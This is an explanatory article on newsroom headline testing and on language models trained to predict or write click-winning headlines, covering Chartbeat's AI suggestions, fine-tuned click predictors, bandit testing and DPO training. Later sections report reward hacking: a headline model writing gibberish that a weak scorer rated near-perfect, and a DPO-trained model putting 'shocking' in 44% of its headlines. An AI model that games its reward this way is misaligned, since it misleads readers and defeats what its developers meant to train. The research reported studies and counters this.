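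Testing requires a lot of readers. At a click-through rate of around 1.5%, a fixed-size test needs roughly 4,900 impressions per headline for an 80% chance of detecting the difference between lifts of 1.23 and 0.77. If the lifts are 1.05 and 0.95, it needs about 103,000 per headline. A small local paper may not get that many impressions before the story is old.

According to *How Gannett’s innovative headline testing benefits local audiences*, by Taboola, which supplies the software, small newsrooms at the large American newspaper chain that can't run useful tests learn from the results at bigger titles such as *USA Today*. The Chartbeat study gives reason to doubt how well such lessons transfer, because they are general rules drawn from other sites' readers.

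### What editors gain and what they fear

Newsrooms were testing headlines well before this study appeared. In ProPublica's *When Machines Learn by Experimenting on Us*, the *New York Times* editor Mark Bulik describes using tests to help home-page stories that were getting fewer readers than expected. "Thirteen of his family died from Ebola. He lived." brought in about eleven times as many readers as "Life after a plague destroyed his world". The winning headline is also more informative, so getting more clicks doesn't always require withholding facts. But this is an extreme case that an editor chose as an example.

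For *Optimizing Content with A/B Headline Testing* (2019), Hagar and Diakopoulos interviewed ten people in 2018 about how newsrooms test headlines. Nine worked at publishers, ranging from traditional news organisations to small blogs, and one worked for a company that sells testing software. Most of the nine were "optimizers", people in audience or social media roles who ran the tests and explained the results to editors. The study included no reporters, so it shows how testing looked to the people most likely to favour it.

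All of them wanted more traffic, but they also described other benefits. One used test results to teach junior writers to find a stronger angle before starting a story. Another said data helped in arguments with editors because both sides accepted it as an "objective third party". For example, if an editor wanted to use a picture of a baby for a story about puppies and babies, the optimizer could point out that readers clicked more on puppies.

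Such arguments depend on past results being a good guide to future ones. Some interviewees had cut back on testing because they thought they already knew what worked, such as including numbers or starting explanatory headlines with "how" or "why". The Chartbeat study, published two years later, suggests they were overconfident. Optimizers who cite a "best practice" may have little more than an opinion, although a single test does show what readers did on that occasion.

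Eight of the ten disliked clickbait and tended to describe it as a fad that readers had rejected. Only one talked about how testing might encourage it. Some reporters had told this person that they deliberately wrote "very clickbaity headlines" to win tests, because winning gave their stories a boost on the site. This is an example of Goodhart's law. The reporters were responding sensibly to a system that rewarded clicks, and the test had no way to detect what they were doing.

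A subtler problem is that variants can give readers different impressions of what a story is about and how worried to be. The *New York Post* tested five headlines for one article on pornography. In one it asked whether watching pornography was harmful to health, in another it promised to reveal how much Americans watched, and a third read "This is what porn does to your brain". The interviewees treated every variant that reached a test as a fair description of the story, and did not consider that choosing by clicks might favour one framing of the news over another.

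Editors could veto any headline they thought was inaccurate or missed the point of the story, and in most newsrooms they decided whether to adopt the winner. The social strategy editor of *The New York Times* told ProPublica that staff there would also "push back" on misleading headlines. One optimizer was unhappy with this arrangement and complained to Hagar and Diakopoulos that newspapers had come to believe it was "ethical to almost be dull".

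In two of the newsrooms, however, the software chose the winner automatically. Staff at one felt that editors had already exercised their judgement, because writers or editors had usually written the variants. That defence is reasonable when editors check every variant beforehand, but the newsroom had also opened testing to more of its staff, which made its standards harder to enforce.

### AI suggestions

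Since 2024, Chartbeat's tool has also been able to write headline variants. According to Chartbeat's *Guide to AI Generated Headline Suggestions*, it uses Anthropic's Claude. In Chartbeat's *In conversation*, the engineer Elaine Liu explains that the software sends the model the article and its current headline, along with any available headlines that won the site's earlier tests. It then tells the model to work in steps, as an editor would. New test results feed back into the system, so headlines that attract clicks become examples for later suggestions.

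Early versions suggested headlines that focused on minor details or had capitalization errors, and one that called a suspect a "murderer". Liu's team adjusted the model and its instructions, and relied on customers and colleagues with newsroom experience to judge accuracy because software was not good at it. Click counts would not have revealed the "murderer" mistake, since that word may well attract more clicks than "suspect".

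So far, there is little evidence that the AI headlines attract more clicks than human ones. In Chartbeat's *What AI Headline Testing reveals about audience engagement*, which covers January to June 2025, AI headlines won 27% of the tests that included them and original headlines won 26%. Chartbeat doesn't say how many AI headlines each test contained. If tests often had two or three AI headlines and only one original, each AI headline was less likely to win than the original.

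The company also reports an average lift in click-through rate of 32% across all tests with AI headlines, compared with 6% in tests without them. But newsrooms chose when to use AI. They may have used it on more important stories or tested more headlines when they did, and either could have produced the difference. Users also had to label headlines as AI-assisted themselves, so some labels are probably wrong.

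Other publishers use AI for headlines without trying to predict clicks. *The New York Times* has an internal tool called Echo that can draft headlines for search engines and summaries of the paper's articles. *Inside The New York Times's A.I. toolkit* (Nguyen, 2025) describes a companion system called Stet, which scores AI-written copy against standards drawn up with editors, including whether a summary conveys the main point and gets the tone right. The scores don't measure whether anyone will want to read the article. Editors also review a random sample of the copy.

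Mail iQ, a system at *Daily Mail* publisher dmg media, drafts social media posts from journalists' articles. Staff must approve its suggestions, according to WAN-IFRA's *How dmg media is building an AI foundational layer for the newsroom* (2026).

Many journalists remain uneasy about AI. Reuters Institute's *AI adoption by UK journalists and their newsrooms* surveyed 1,004 journalists in late 2024. Only 16% used AI at least monthly to produce parts of articles such as headlines, though that figure may well have risen since. About 60% were extremely concerned about its effect on public trust in journalism, and 57% about accuracy. In June 2026, Anika Collier Navaroli warned in Columbia Journalism Review's *Should AI Write My Headline?* that journalists who paste unpublished stories into a chatbot don't know what will happen to the text. Chartbeat says that neither Anthropic nor Amazon, which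 hosts the model, uses Chartbeat customers' articles for training.

Chartbeat advises staff to review every AI-suggested headline and lets them edit it before a test. When the test ends, its software automatically shows the winning headline to all readers. Editors who use the tool this way therefore need to reject misleading headlines before the test, when they don't yet know how many clicks they might lose.

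## Language models trained to predict clicks

A language model processes the headline as a whole, unlike the averaged word embeddings that Hagar and colleagues used, and it has already learned a good deal from its training text about what interests people. An editor can score headlines by asking the model which one readers will click. Alternatively, a developer can fine-tune the model (train it further) on the results of past headline tests.

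Jung and An (2026), in *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior*, gave pairs of headlines from Upworthy's tests to Qwen3-8B, an open language model with 8 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). When they asked which headline it would click on, it picked the one that had drawn more clicks 53.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. After fine-tuning on Upworthy's click counts, it was right 87.4% of the time. Claude Opus 5.5, a much more capable commercial model, was right 72.1% of the time when they asked it once about each pair.

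### Asking and training

Jung and An left out tests from the months when Upworthy's testing was faulty. They trained the model on tests from before October 2014 and evaluated it on later ones. Each of the 2,892 evaluation pairs came from a different test. The two headlines in a pair shared an article, an image and an introduction, and their click-through rates differed significantly.

In one pair, "She says this superhero has a mental illness and I agree" had a click-through rate of 1.20%, compared with 0.27% for "Batman has PTSD but no one is calling him 'crazy'. What gives?" Qwen and Opus both chose the Batman headline when prompted, while a fine-tuned Qwen chose the other. Jung and An selected this example because both prompted models got it wrong, so it isn't typical. The winning headline withholds the superhero's name, so the example still shows what a model trained on clicks can learn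 to favour.

More elaborate prompting helped only a little. When Jung and An had Opus reason at length and took the majority of five answers, it reached 73.7% on a sample of 600 pairs. Claude Sonnet 5.5 improved from 62.8% to 71.2% when shown the ten most similar pairs from the training data and their winners. A panel of eight simulated readers, each with a written personality, got 71.0% on the sample. None of these methods clearly beat a logistic regression on headline embeddings, a far simpler model trained on the results of headline tests.

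The table shows the main results. Jung and An did not measure top-1 accuracy for the commercial models, to save money.

| Scorer | Pair accuracy | Top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 25.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, asked | 53.7% | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5, asked once | 72.1% | – |
| Logistic regression on embeddings | 74.7% | – |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on click-through rates | 82.7% | 43.4% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on pairs | 85.5% | 45.4% |
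| Qwen3-8B, trained on click shares | 86.5% | 46.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on click counts | 87.4% | 47.0% |

Model size matters much less than training. After fine-tuning, a version of Qwen with 0.6 billion parameters, about one thirteenth as many as the larger model, reached 83.2% and beat every model that was only prompted.

Qwen's results could partly reflect memorization, since its training data may have included the public archive or the winning headlines on Upworthy's site. Jung and An tested for this by having the model complete the second half of each of 600 headlines. It completed only one exactly, and it recalled winners no more often than losers. The test doesn't rule out subtler kinds of memorization, but if Qwen had memorized the winners, it should also have scored higher than 53.7% before fine-tuning.

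### From click counts to a headline score

The most accurate version learns from the number of impressions and clicks that each headline received. It reads one headline, followed by a question about whether the reader would click and an instruction to answer "click" or "skip". The software doesn't wait for an answer. It looks at the probabilities the model assigns to the two words and calculates a headline term:

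h = log [ P(click) / P(skip) ]

The term is zero when the two words are equally likely and rises as "click" becomes more likely. The software then adds an article term, *a*, which is the same for every headline in a test, and converts the sum into a predicted click-through rate, r, with the logistic function:

r = 1 / (1 + e^−(a + h))

The logistic function turns any number into a rate between 0 and 1. An invented example with two stories shows what the article term does.

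| Story | Article term | Headline term | Predicted click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrity wedding, good headline | −4.0 | 0.3 | 2.41% |
| Celebrity wedding, poor headline | −4.0 | −0.1 | 1.63% |
| Water policy, good headline | −5.0 | 0.3 | 0.90% |
| Water policy, poor headline | −5.0 | −0.1 | 0.61% |

The poor wedding headline gets nearly twice the click-through rate of the good water headline because more people want to read about the wedding. A model trained directly on these rates might rate the poor headline as better written, or treat mentioning a wedding as a good technique. Adding a term for each article lets the model attribute the wedding's popularity to the story, so the headline terms only have to account for the difference in clicks between the two wedding headlines.

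Training consists of adjusting the model until its predicted rates fit the recorded clicks as well as possible. The measure of fit is the binomial log-likelihood, which for a headline with n impressions and c clicks is:

c log r + (n − c) log(1 − r)

For Upworthy's Yoko Ono headline, which got 34 clicks from 2,734 impressions, the formula's value is highest when r is 1.24%, the observed rate. The formula also gives more weight to larger samples. A headline with 340 clicks from 27,340 impressions would have the same rate but pull the model towards it ten times as strongly.

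Before each adjustment, the software sets the article term so that the predicted clicks in a test add up to the actual total. The three fracking headlines got 68 clicks between them, so their predicted clicks must also add up to 68. The model can therefore improve its fit only by dividing the 68 clicks among the three headlines more accurately, not by learning that stories about fracking attract few readers.

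An editor can compare two headlines for a new story without knowing the article term, because it is the same for both. The headline with the higher headline term gets the higher prediction. Without the article term, however, the model can't predict how many people will read the story or whether it will do better than a different story.

The argument for the article term is sound, but Jung and An could not measure how much the term helps. When they gave every story the same article term, pair accuracy fell by 34 percentage points, but part of that drop occurred because the training run never reached a good solution.

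Jung and An fine-tuned the model with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added parameters, in this case about 44 million. The run took 78 minutes on a single Apple computer.

### Counts, shares and pairs

Jung and An also trained Qwen in three other ways. The first was to predict each headline's click-through rate relative to the average for its test. This method had the lowest accuracy of the four, perhaps because it treats rates based on a few clicks and rates based on hundreds as equally reliable.

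They also trained the model on pairs of headlines, teaching it to pick the winner. This is simple, but it ignores the margin of the win. When Jung and An changed the count-based method to learn only from wins and losses, its pair accuracy fell by 1.9 points.

The remaining method uses click shares. The model receives up to eight headlines from a test, each labelled with a letter, and learns to give each letter a probability that matches the headline's share of the total click-through rate. In the fracking test, the shares are about 22% for the water supply headline, 29% for the five-minute headline and 49% for the Yoko Ono headline.

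Before training the count-based model, Jung and An committed to comparing it with the best alternative, which turned out to be the model trained on shares. The count-based model was 0.9 points ahead, but the 95% confidence interval for its lead ran from 0.2 points behind to 2.0 ahead, so they could not conclude that it was better. When they averaged three training runs of each model, the lead shrank to 0.4 points.

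There is a mathematical reason to expect similar results from the count-based and share-based methods. When click-through rates are low, as they are at Upworthy, a count-based model with a fitted article term learns almost entirely from how a test's clicks divide among its headlines, which is also what the share-based method learns from. The methods differ mainly in that the count-based one gives more weight to tests with more clicks and processes each headline separately instead of alongside the others in its test.

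The number of past tests a publisher has probably matters more than which of these methods it uses. The share-based model scored 77.8% when trained on a quarter of the data (1,884 sets of headlines), 84.5% when trained on half, and 86.5% when trained on all of it. A publisher with only a few hundred tests might do no better by training a model than by asking a strong commercial one, which needs no past tests.

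### Where asked models go wrong

When language models are asked to pick the headline that will get more clicks, they overrate questions. Jung and An calculated the correlation between having a question mark and winning, where a negative number means that questions tend to lose. The correlation was −0.174 in the actual clicks but +0.075 in Qwen's choices before fine-tuning, so Qwen tended to pick questions. Opus's correlation was also negative, at −0.072, but less than half as strong as the one in the actual clicks. After fine-tuning on pairs, Qwen's correlation was −0.165, close to the real one.

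Qwen still favoured question marks when Jung and An asked which headline had got the higher click-through rate instead of which it would click on, so the phrasing of the question doesn't explain the error. Asking about click-through rates did improve overall accuracy, to 57.0% for Qwen. An editor who wants a model's advice would therefore do better to ask which headline readers clicked on more than which one the model would click on.

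Models that are asked to choose between headlines can also be inconsistent. When Jung and An swapped the order of the two headlines, Sonnet made the same choice in 72% of pairs. A version of Qwen3-8B trained for conversation made the same choice in only 27% when asked which headline it would click, so its answers depended mostly on position.

Jung and An describe the errors of the models they asked as a gap between stated preferences and actual behaviour, and compare the models to people who dislike clickbait but click on it anyway. The comparison is plausible, but they didn't survey any people. Their results show that the models' answers differ from readers' clicks, but not whether readers' own answers would differ in the same way.

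Fine-tuning also teaches a model the habits of one audience. The fine-tuned models favour longer headlines, for example, which tended to win at Upworthy but not in Chartbeat's tests. Jung and An did not try their model on another publisher's tests, so nobody knows how close to 87% it would score with other publishers or today's readers.

### Where training gives no advantage

Jung and An repeated the comparison on three other kinds of behaviour, with mixed results. The first was choosing which news story to read. They used records from Microsoft News to give models the headlines of up to five different articles that one person had seen, and asked which the person had clicked. Random guessing would be right about 22% of the time.

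A Qwen model trained on these clicks got 28.9%. When Jung and An also gave it up to ten headlines that the person had clicked before, it reached 38.2%. But Sonnet, which had no training on clicks, improved just as much with the same history. On 3,000 new cases, Sonnet got 38.6% and the trained model 38.1%. A person's click history was far more useful than knowledge of what readers in general click on. This task involves different stories, unlike a headline test, so it depends heavily on personal interests.

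The second behaviour was watch time on Kuaishou, a Chinese video app. The models were given the captions of two videos shown to the same person on the same day and had to predict which one the person watched to the end or for longer than about 18 seconds. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Without information about the viewer, the trained model was right 56.2% of the time, and no other method did better. With the viewer's history, Sonnet reached 59.4%, while the trained model hardly improved. Jung and An suspect that their training failed to teach the model to use the history.

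Training did help with predicting likes. The task was to tell whether a short video was in the top or bottom quarter for likes per view. Given the title and category, the trained model was right 71.8% of the time and Sonnet 60.6%. When Jung and An added written descriptions of four frames from each video, the trained model's accuracy rose to 79.1% and Sonnet's barely changed. Some of the trained model's success with titles may simply come from their length, which alone gave 68.6% accuracy.

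The watch-time result suggests that replacing clicks with a better measure may be hard, because text that is very useful for predicting whether people will click may be of little use for predicting whether they will stay. However, video captions differ from news headlines, and a model that could also read the article might predict reading time better.

### How 87% and 47% describe the same model

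The count-based model has a pair accuracy of 87.4% and a top-1 accuracy of 47.0%. These figures measure different tasks, so the lower top-1 accuracy is not in itself a sign of failure.

Suppose four headlines get 50, 48, 47 and 25 clicks from 3,000 impressions each, and a scorer ranks the last one lowest but orders the other three at random. Jung and An took only one pair from each test, the one with the strongest statistical evidence of a difference, which here would be the headlines with 50 and 25 clicks. The scorer would get that pair right, but it would pick the most-clicked of the four headlines only a third of the time.

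Most real tests contain close contests like these. In the July 2024 draft of *LOLA*, Ye and colleagues compared every pair of headlines within Upworthy's tests and found a significant difference in only 28% of the pairs. Jung and An's pair accuracy leaves out the third of their evaluation tests that had no suitable pair, but their top-1 accuracy includes those tests.

Chance also decides many close headline tests. If two headlines have true click-through rates of 1.5% and 1.4%, and each gets 3,117 impressions, the better one will get more clicks only about 63% of the time. A model that always picked the better headline would still appear wrong in more than a third of such tests. These are also the tests in which a publisher loses the fewest clicks by picking the wrong headline.

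The same choice of measure changed how Ye and colleagues presented their own work. Their July 2024 draft tested scorers on pairs of headlines that differed significantly, and a fine-tuned Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters was right 83.4% of the time. By November they had switched to picking the winner from all the headlines in a test. The same model was then right 46.9% of the time, which they described as only marginally better than random.

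Jung and An's model improved on guessing by about 22 points, compared with about 14 for Ye and colleagues' model, although their scores were almost identical at 47.0% and 46.9%. Guessing would have got only 25.1% on Jung and An's evaluation tests, but 33.0% on Ye and colleagues'. Ye and colleagues chose their evaluation tests from the archive at random, whereas Jung and An used later tests, which is closer to how a publisher would use a scorer.

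The 87% figure is also compatible with the ceiling of between 74% and 85% suggested by Chartbeat's repeated two-headline tests, because that ceiling applies to those tests and depends on how clearly their headlines differed. Some of the repeated tests may have compared headlines that were almost equally appealing.

Jung and An's pairs were easier. They usually had several headlines to choose from in each test and took the two with the most clearly separated click rates, so the best achievable accuracy on them should be higher. Even so, the small Qwen model's accuracy fell from 87.1% in the third of pairs with the largest gaps in click rate to 79.8% in the third with the smallest. Accuracy should be lower still for an editor choosing between two good drafts.

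### Small models and simpler methods

Before fine-tuning, Ye and colleagues asked OpenAI's models to pick the catchiest headline in each test. GPT-3.5 did no better than guessing. GPT-4 chose correctly 37.9% of the time, and 40.0% after seeing two examples with the winners marked. When the researchers deliberately marked the wrong headlines as winners, GPT-4's accuracy was still 38.8%. The examples seem to have shown GPT-4 what kind of answer to give without teaching it much about what readers like.

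A linear regression on OpenAI's embeddings got 46.3%, almost the same as the fine-tuned Llama model, so fine-tuning gave little if any advantage. Fine-tuning did better in Jung and An's study, where all four fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter models beat a regression on embeddings by at least eight points, although the study used different embeddings.

In *Comparative Analysis of Low-Rank Adaptation in Large Language Models versus Dense Embedding*, Sirsat, Sethi and colleagues (2026) found that a fine-tuned Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters did worse than a small neural network trained on embeddings. Its top-1 accuracy was 35.7%, compared with 42.8% for the network. They describe the data as proprietary, but the dataset has "lola" in its name and contains 3,263 tests, the same number that Ye and colleagues used for evaluation. If it is the same set, guessing would get 33.0%, only 2.7 percentage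 points less than the fine-tuned model.

Jung and An's small Qwen model had the same number of parameters as Sirsat and colleagues' model and did much better than a regression on embeddings, though they tested it on pairs of headlines. The difference is probably due to training. Sirsat and colleagues trained their model to write the label of the winning headline, which ignores how the other headlines performed. In about 2% of tests, it named an option that did not exist. Jung and An calculated a score for each headline from their model's probabilities, so it could not make this error.

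Sirsat and colleagues suggest that their model's original training biased it toward clickbait, while readers in their data often preferred clearer, more informative headlines. They give no figures for either claim, and the second is hard to reconcile with other research on Upworthy's readers, who usually preferred the vaguer headline.

### Predictions as imaginary readers

A model that picks the best of four headlines about half the time can't replace a live test, but the test can start from the model's predictions. *LOLA* (Ye and colleagues, final version 2025) is named after a method for doing this, which treats each prediction as though some imaginary readers had already seen the headline.

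Suppose a model predicts a click-through rate of 1% for a headline, and the publisher gives the prediction the same weight as 1,000 impressions. The headline then starts the test with 10 imaginary clicks from 1,000 imaginary impressions. If it gets 10 clicks from its first 500 real impressions, the combined estimate is 20 clicks from 1,500 impressions, or 1.33%, which is between the predicted 1% and the observed 2%. The prediction affects the estimate less as real impressions accumulate.

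The publisher can choose the number of imaginary impressions by trying several values on old tests. Ye and colleagues settled on 1,000. The number should be higher for a more accurate scorer and zero for a useless one.

Instead of dividing readers equally until the test ends, LOLA decides which headline to show at each impression, using a family of methods that statisticians call *bandits*. For every headline, it calculates an optimistic estimate:

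estimated click-through rate + 0.08 × √(log t / n)

Here t is the total number of impressions in the test so far, and n is the number for this headline. The second part is a bonus for uncertainty, which is large when few people have seen the headline and shrinks as more do. The software shows the headline with the highest optimistic estimate, so a headline can be shown either because it has done well or because relatively few people have seen it.

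LOLA calculates this estimate twice, once with only the real readers and once with the imaginary ones included, and uses the lower result. In the example, if four headlines have had 500 real impressions each, the estimate from real readers is 2.99% and the combined one is 1.90%, so LOLA uses 1.90%. Using the lower figure protects against predictions that are much too high. If the scorer had predicted 4% and the headline got only 5 clicks from 500 real impressions, the combined estimate would be 3.57%, but LOLA would use the 1.99% estimate from real readers. This method gives less protection to a good headline whose prediction is too low, which Ye and colleagues consider a smaller risk.

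They compared LOLA with three alternatives in simulations based on Upworthy's results. The table shows how many more clicks it got.

| Impressions available per headline | Gain over an ordinary test | Gain over a bandit without predictions | Gain over predictions alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.7% | 7.0% | 0.1% |
| 200 | 8.2% | 5.0% | 1.8% |
| 1,000 | 5.1% | 2.2% | 5.0% |

With very few readers, a publisher could rely on the scorer alone, since LOLA's 0.1% advantage could easily be due to chance. As the number of readers grows, the live results become more useful and the predictions help less. The method therefore best suits small publishers and stories that soon go out of date, but a small publisher may not have enough past tests to train a good scorer.

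The gains over ordinary testing are probably larger than a big publisher would see. The simulated ordinary test used a fifth of the impressions to choose a winner. With 1,000 impressions per headline, that left only 200 per headline for the test, enough for about three clicks on a typical Upworthy headline. The median in Upworthy's real tests was 3,117. Many publishers also use software, such as Chartbeat's, that already sends more readers to the leading headline. For them, the gain over a bandit without predictions is a better guide.

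All these results come from simulations that treated each headline's recorded click-through rate as its true rate. Some of the recorded differences were due to chance, so the simulated headlines probably differed more than the real ones did. Ye and colleagues did not run LOLA on a live site. They note that it could maximise time spent on an article instead of clicks, which would let publishers penalise headlines that disappoint readers. This would require a scorer that predicts reading time, and Jung and An's results with watch time suggest that this may be hard.

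### Replacing readers altogether

Some companies would like to ask a language model how readers would respond instead of running a live test. In *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026) examined when this would give the right answer. All three work at Spotify, which runs many live tests on its users.

A model's predictions don't have to match human behaviour exactly, because a company can correct them using results from past tests. If the predictions are always twice as high as the real click-through rates, the company can halve them. The correction works only if the model's prediction captures everything about the change being tested that affects readers, and if the relationship between predictions and clicks is the same in the new test as in the old ones.

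Question headlines show how the first condition can fail. Suppose a model predicts a 1.5% click rate for two headlines, one of which is a question. If the model underestimates how much readers dislike questions, the question will tend to get a lower click rate than the other headline. A correction based on the prediction alone would treat the two headlines the same.

Persson and colleagues tested the method on 417 Upworthy tests in which one headline was a question and the other was not. Among real readers, questions lowered the click-through rate by 0.116 percentage points on average. The researchers then asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, to predict each headline's rate ten times and averaged its answers. In these predictions, questions lowered the rate by 0.045 points, or 39% of the real effect. Like Opus in Jung and An's study, the model predicted the right direction but underestimated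 the effect.

After correction with human data, the estimated effect rose to between 0.056 and 0.079 points, depending on the statistical method. The two more flexible methods recovered only 62% and 68% of the human effect. Persson and colleagues say these methods close the gap, because their results no longer differ significantly from the human one. That reading is generous, because with 417 tests the remaining gap was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

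The correction also required thousands of human tests, which the company had hoped to avoid. Past results can show that a correction is wrong but not that it will work for a new kind of headline, and Persson and colleagues conclude that companies still need to test new ideas on people.

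## Language models trained to write headlines that win clicks

Developers can also use records of reader behaviour to train a language model to write headlines. This training risks rewarding wording that no editor would have put into a headline test.

### Nonsense with a near-perfect score

An early attempt, *Clickbait?* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2019), ran into this problem almost immediately. It used *reinforcement learning* to train a model to write more sensational Chinese headlines. In this method, the model writes a headline, a scorer gives the headline a number called a reward, and the software adjusts the model to make high-scoring headlines more likely.

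The researchers had no click data, so they built their scorer using comment counts. They collected about 171,000 headlines that had drawn many comments on Tencent News, a large Chinese site, and treated these as sensational. They trained the scorer to distinguish these from headlines that a summarisation model had written for posts from another site. On 100 headlines labelled by 11 people, the scorer agreed with the majority 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

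The scorer is weak, perhaps partly because its sensational training examples all came from people and its dull ones all came from a machine, so it could do well in training by recognising machine-written text. Xu and colleagues also tried using human headlines with few comments as the dull examples, but accuracy fell to 60%.

When trained to maximise this score, the headline writer produced a headline that translates as "Ten design principles for wearable devices, this message message pity introduction". The scorer gave it 0.99996 out of 1. The scorer had been trained only on more or less readable headlines, so it had not learned to mark down gibberish.

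Their remedy was to mix the reward with imitation, which trains the model to reproduce the headline a person wrote for the same text. A fixed mixture works badly when the human headline is dull, because imitation then pulls the model towards dullness while the reward pulls it the other way. Xu and colleagues therefore let the scorer set the mixture separately for each human headline:

loss = (1 − s) × reward loss + s × imitation loss

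Here s is the human headline's sensationalism score, and training minimizes the loss. The model mostly learns to imitate the human headline when s is 0.9, and mostly learns to increase the reward when s is 0.2. Most of the human headlines scored close to zero, so the reward still dominated and a few unnatural phrases remained. The researchers fixed this by dropping training headlines that scored below 0.1.

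Ten people then judged headlines for 50 articles.

| Source of headlines | Judged sensational | Judged fluent |
|---|---|---|
| Summarisation model | 42.6% | 80.0% |
| Reward and imitation, fixed mixture | 51.8% | 79.4% |
| Reward and imitation, adjusted mixture | 60.8% | 79.4% |
| People | 57.8% | 80.6% |

With the adjusted mixture, the model wrote headlines about as sensational as human ones and no longer produced gibberish. But the judges assessed only whether a headline was sensational and fluent, not whether it was true to the article. For one article, the summarisation model wrote "View: the trap of economic recovery in India", and the trained model wrote "Will India become the next China?" The two headlines give readers nearly opposite ideas of the story. A fluent but misleading headline is also harder for an editor to catch than gibberish.

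### Learning from winners and losers

Newer language models write fluently from the start, but asking one for an engaging headline may not be enough to win more clicks. *Large Language Models for Social Networks* (2024) found that email subject lines ChatGPT wrote to be engaging brought no more visits than lines made by simple rules. This gives companies a reason to train a model on their own test results.

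In *Why it Works*, Wang, Sudhir and Zhou (2025) trained a language model on Upworthy's headline tests. They added the text of the articles to the archive's headlines so that the model could learn to write a headline from an article. K. Sudhir of the Yale School of Management presented the work in *Engaging Content, Not Clickbait* (2026).

The slides include a test of two headlines about the death penalty. One, about the $3 million cost of an execution, got 19 clicks from 3,017 impressions. The other, which ended "But This?", got 26 from 2,974. Sudhir attributes the second headline's 38% higher click-through rate to its framing, but chance would produce a gap at least that large about 27% of the time (z = 1.10). A model trained on many such pairs learns partly from random differences in clicks.

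The standard way to train on pairs is *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It needs no separate scorer. The software keeps a frozen copy of the original model, called the reference, and trains another copy to make winning headlines more likely and losing ones less likely than they are under the reference. For each pair, it tries to reduce this loss:

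loss = −log σ( β log [π(w) / π₀(w)] − β log [π(l) / π₀(l)] )

The winning headline is w and the losing one is l. π(w) is the probability that the trained copy writes w when given the article, and π₀(w) is the same probability for the reference. The logistic function, σ, converts the number in the brackets into what can be read as the model's estimate of the probability that w beats l. The developer chooses the value of β.

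At the start, the two copies are identical, so both ratios are 1, the confidence is 50% and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the winner three times as likely as it was and the loser half as likely. With β at 0.5, the confidence rises to 71% and the loss falls to 0.34. With β at 0.1, the same change raises the confidence only to 54% and the loss is still 0.61, so training continues to raise the winner's likelihood relative to the loser's.

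To reach 90% confidence about a pair, the model has to shift the odds between the two headlines by a factor of 81 if β is 0.5, and about 3.5 billion if β is 0.1. A headline's probability is the product of the probabilities of its words, so over 15 words the larger factor comes to only about 4.3 per word. The lower β is, the further the model can move from the reference.

Both headlines belong to the same article, so the article's popularity cancels out when they are compared, as it does with the article term that Jung and An used. Each update to the model is larger when it gets the order of the two headlines badly wrong.

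### "Shocking" in 44% of headlines

*From What Works to Why It Works*, the newest abstract of the Yale study, reports that standard fine-tuning on the Upworthy pairs raised the share of the model's headlines containing the word "shocking" from 0.7% to 43.7%. Hyperbole in general also increased. Sudhir reports that clickbait phrases became 10 to 25 times as common and that the vocabulary narrowed sharply, with the model overusing its five most common words and almost never using words outside the 500 most common.

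A fairly mild preference in the data could have this effect. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues start from the goal of earning a high reward while staying close to the reference, and show that the ideal model for this goal writes each headline with a probability proportional to:

π₀(headline) × exp(reward / β)

Suppose every headline containing "shocking" gets the same small bonus in reward. Raising the word's frequency from 0.7% to 43.7% of headlines multiplies the odds of using it by 110. If β is 0.1, a bonus of 0.47 is enough to produce that increase, which corresponds to a headline with the word beating an otherwise equal one about 62% of the time. If β is 0.5, the headline would have to win about 91% of the time. These values of β are only illustrations, but they show why a word with a small advantage in old tests can end up in much of a model's output.

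Training without a separate scorer does not prevent this. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods with a range of values for β. As the models moved away from the reference, the quality of their summaries, as judged by GPT-4, rose and then fell. With the loosest limits on this movement, quality often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The smallest model relied most heavily on simple features such as length. The experiments did not involve headlines, where a single dramatic word would be another such feature.

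Wang and colleagues call the rise of "shocking" reward hacking. The label fits if the model was meant to learn how to present a story well, because repeating one word is a shortcut. It is less clear that the shortcut would fail to win clicks, which is what the tests measured. Readers might click on all those headlines, at least for a while. But the old tests come from a site where "shocking" did not appear in nearly every other headline, so they don't measure how readers would respond if it did. The word would probably lose its effect with so much repetition.

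### Adding reasons to the training

The Yale team's remedy is to give the model explanations of why headlines win, along with the examples. First, a language model that can reason at length receives a small batch of headline pairs and proposes reasons why the winners won. The study's examples include opening a curiosity gap, building the headline around a protagonist, and adding details that matter to the particular audience.

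Asking for reasons does little by itself to prevent clickbait. In *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* (2026), a system produced the hypothesis that words such as "secret", "never told" and "shocking" help a headline win by making readers curious. Training a model on that reason would encourage it to use such words, which is what the Yale team wanted to prevent.

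The team therefore tests whether each proposed reason improves the model's headlines across the whole range of training data, not just on the few pairs it came from. The researchers then search over combinations of reasons and keep the set that works best, because two reasons that help separately may do no better together than either does alone. They turn the chosen set into a block of text, called K, and condition fine-tuning on it. In the formula, every probability of a headline given the article becomes the probability of that headline given the article and K.

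Wang and colleagues describe β as limiting how far the model moves from the reference model, and K as limiting the direction in which it moves. In standard DPO, the model has to learn what the winning headlines have in common without guidance, and a frequent word such as "shocking" is easy to learn. If K already includes an instruction to build the headline around a person, that instruction can account for many of the winners, so training pushes the model less toward "shocking". This is a plausible explanation of why the method works, though better results don't prove it.

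According to *From What Works to Why It Works*, the method reduced clickbait, hyperbole and the loss of vocabulary without targeting them directly. Its advantage was greatest when training data were scarce. Sudhir reports in his slides much higher engagement performance with only a quarter of the tests. This would help small publishers, though they would still need enough tests to check the proposed reasons.

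The researchers compared their method with reasons from human experts, reasons from a language model that had not seen the data, four other automatic ways of generating hypotheses, and a direct penalty on clickbait. None of these improved every measure. The penalty may still have reduced clickbait but made the headlines worse in some other way.

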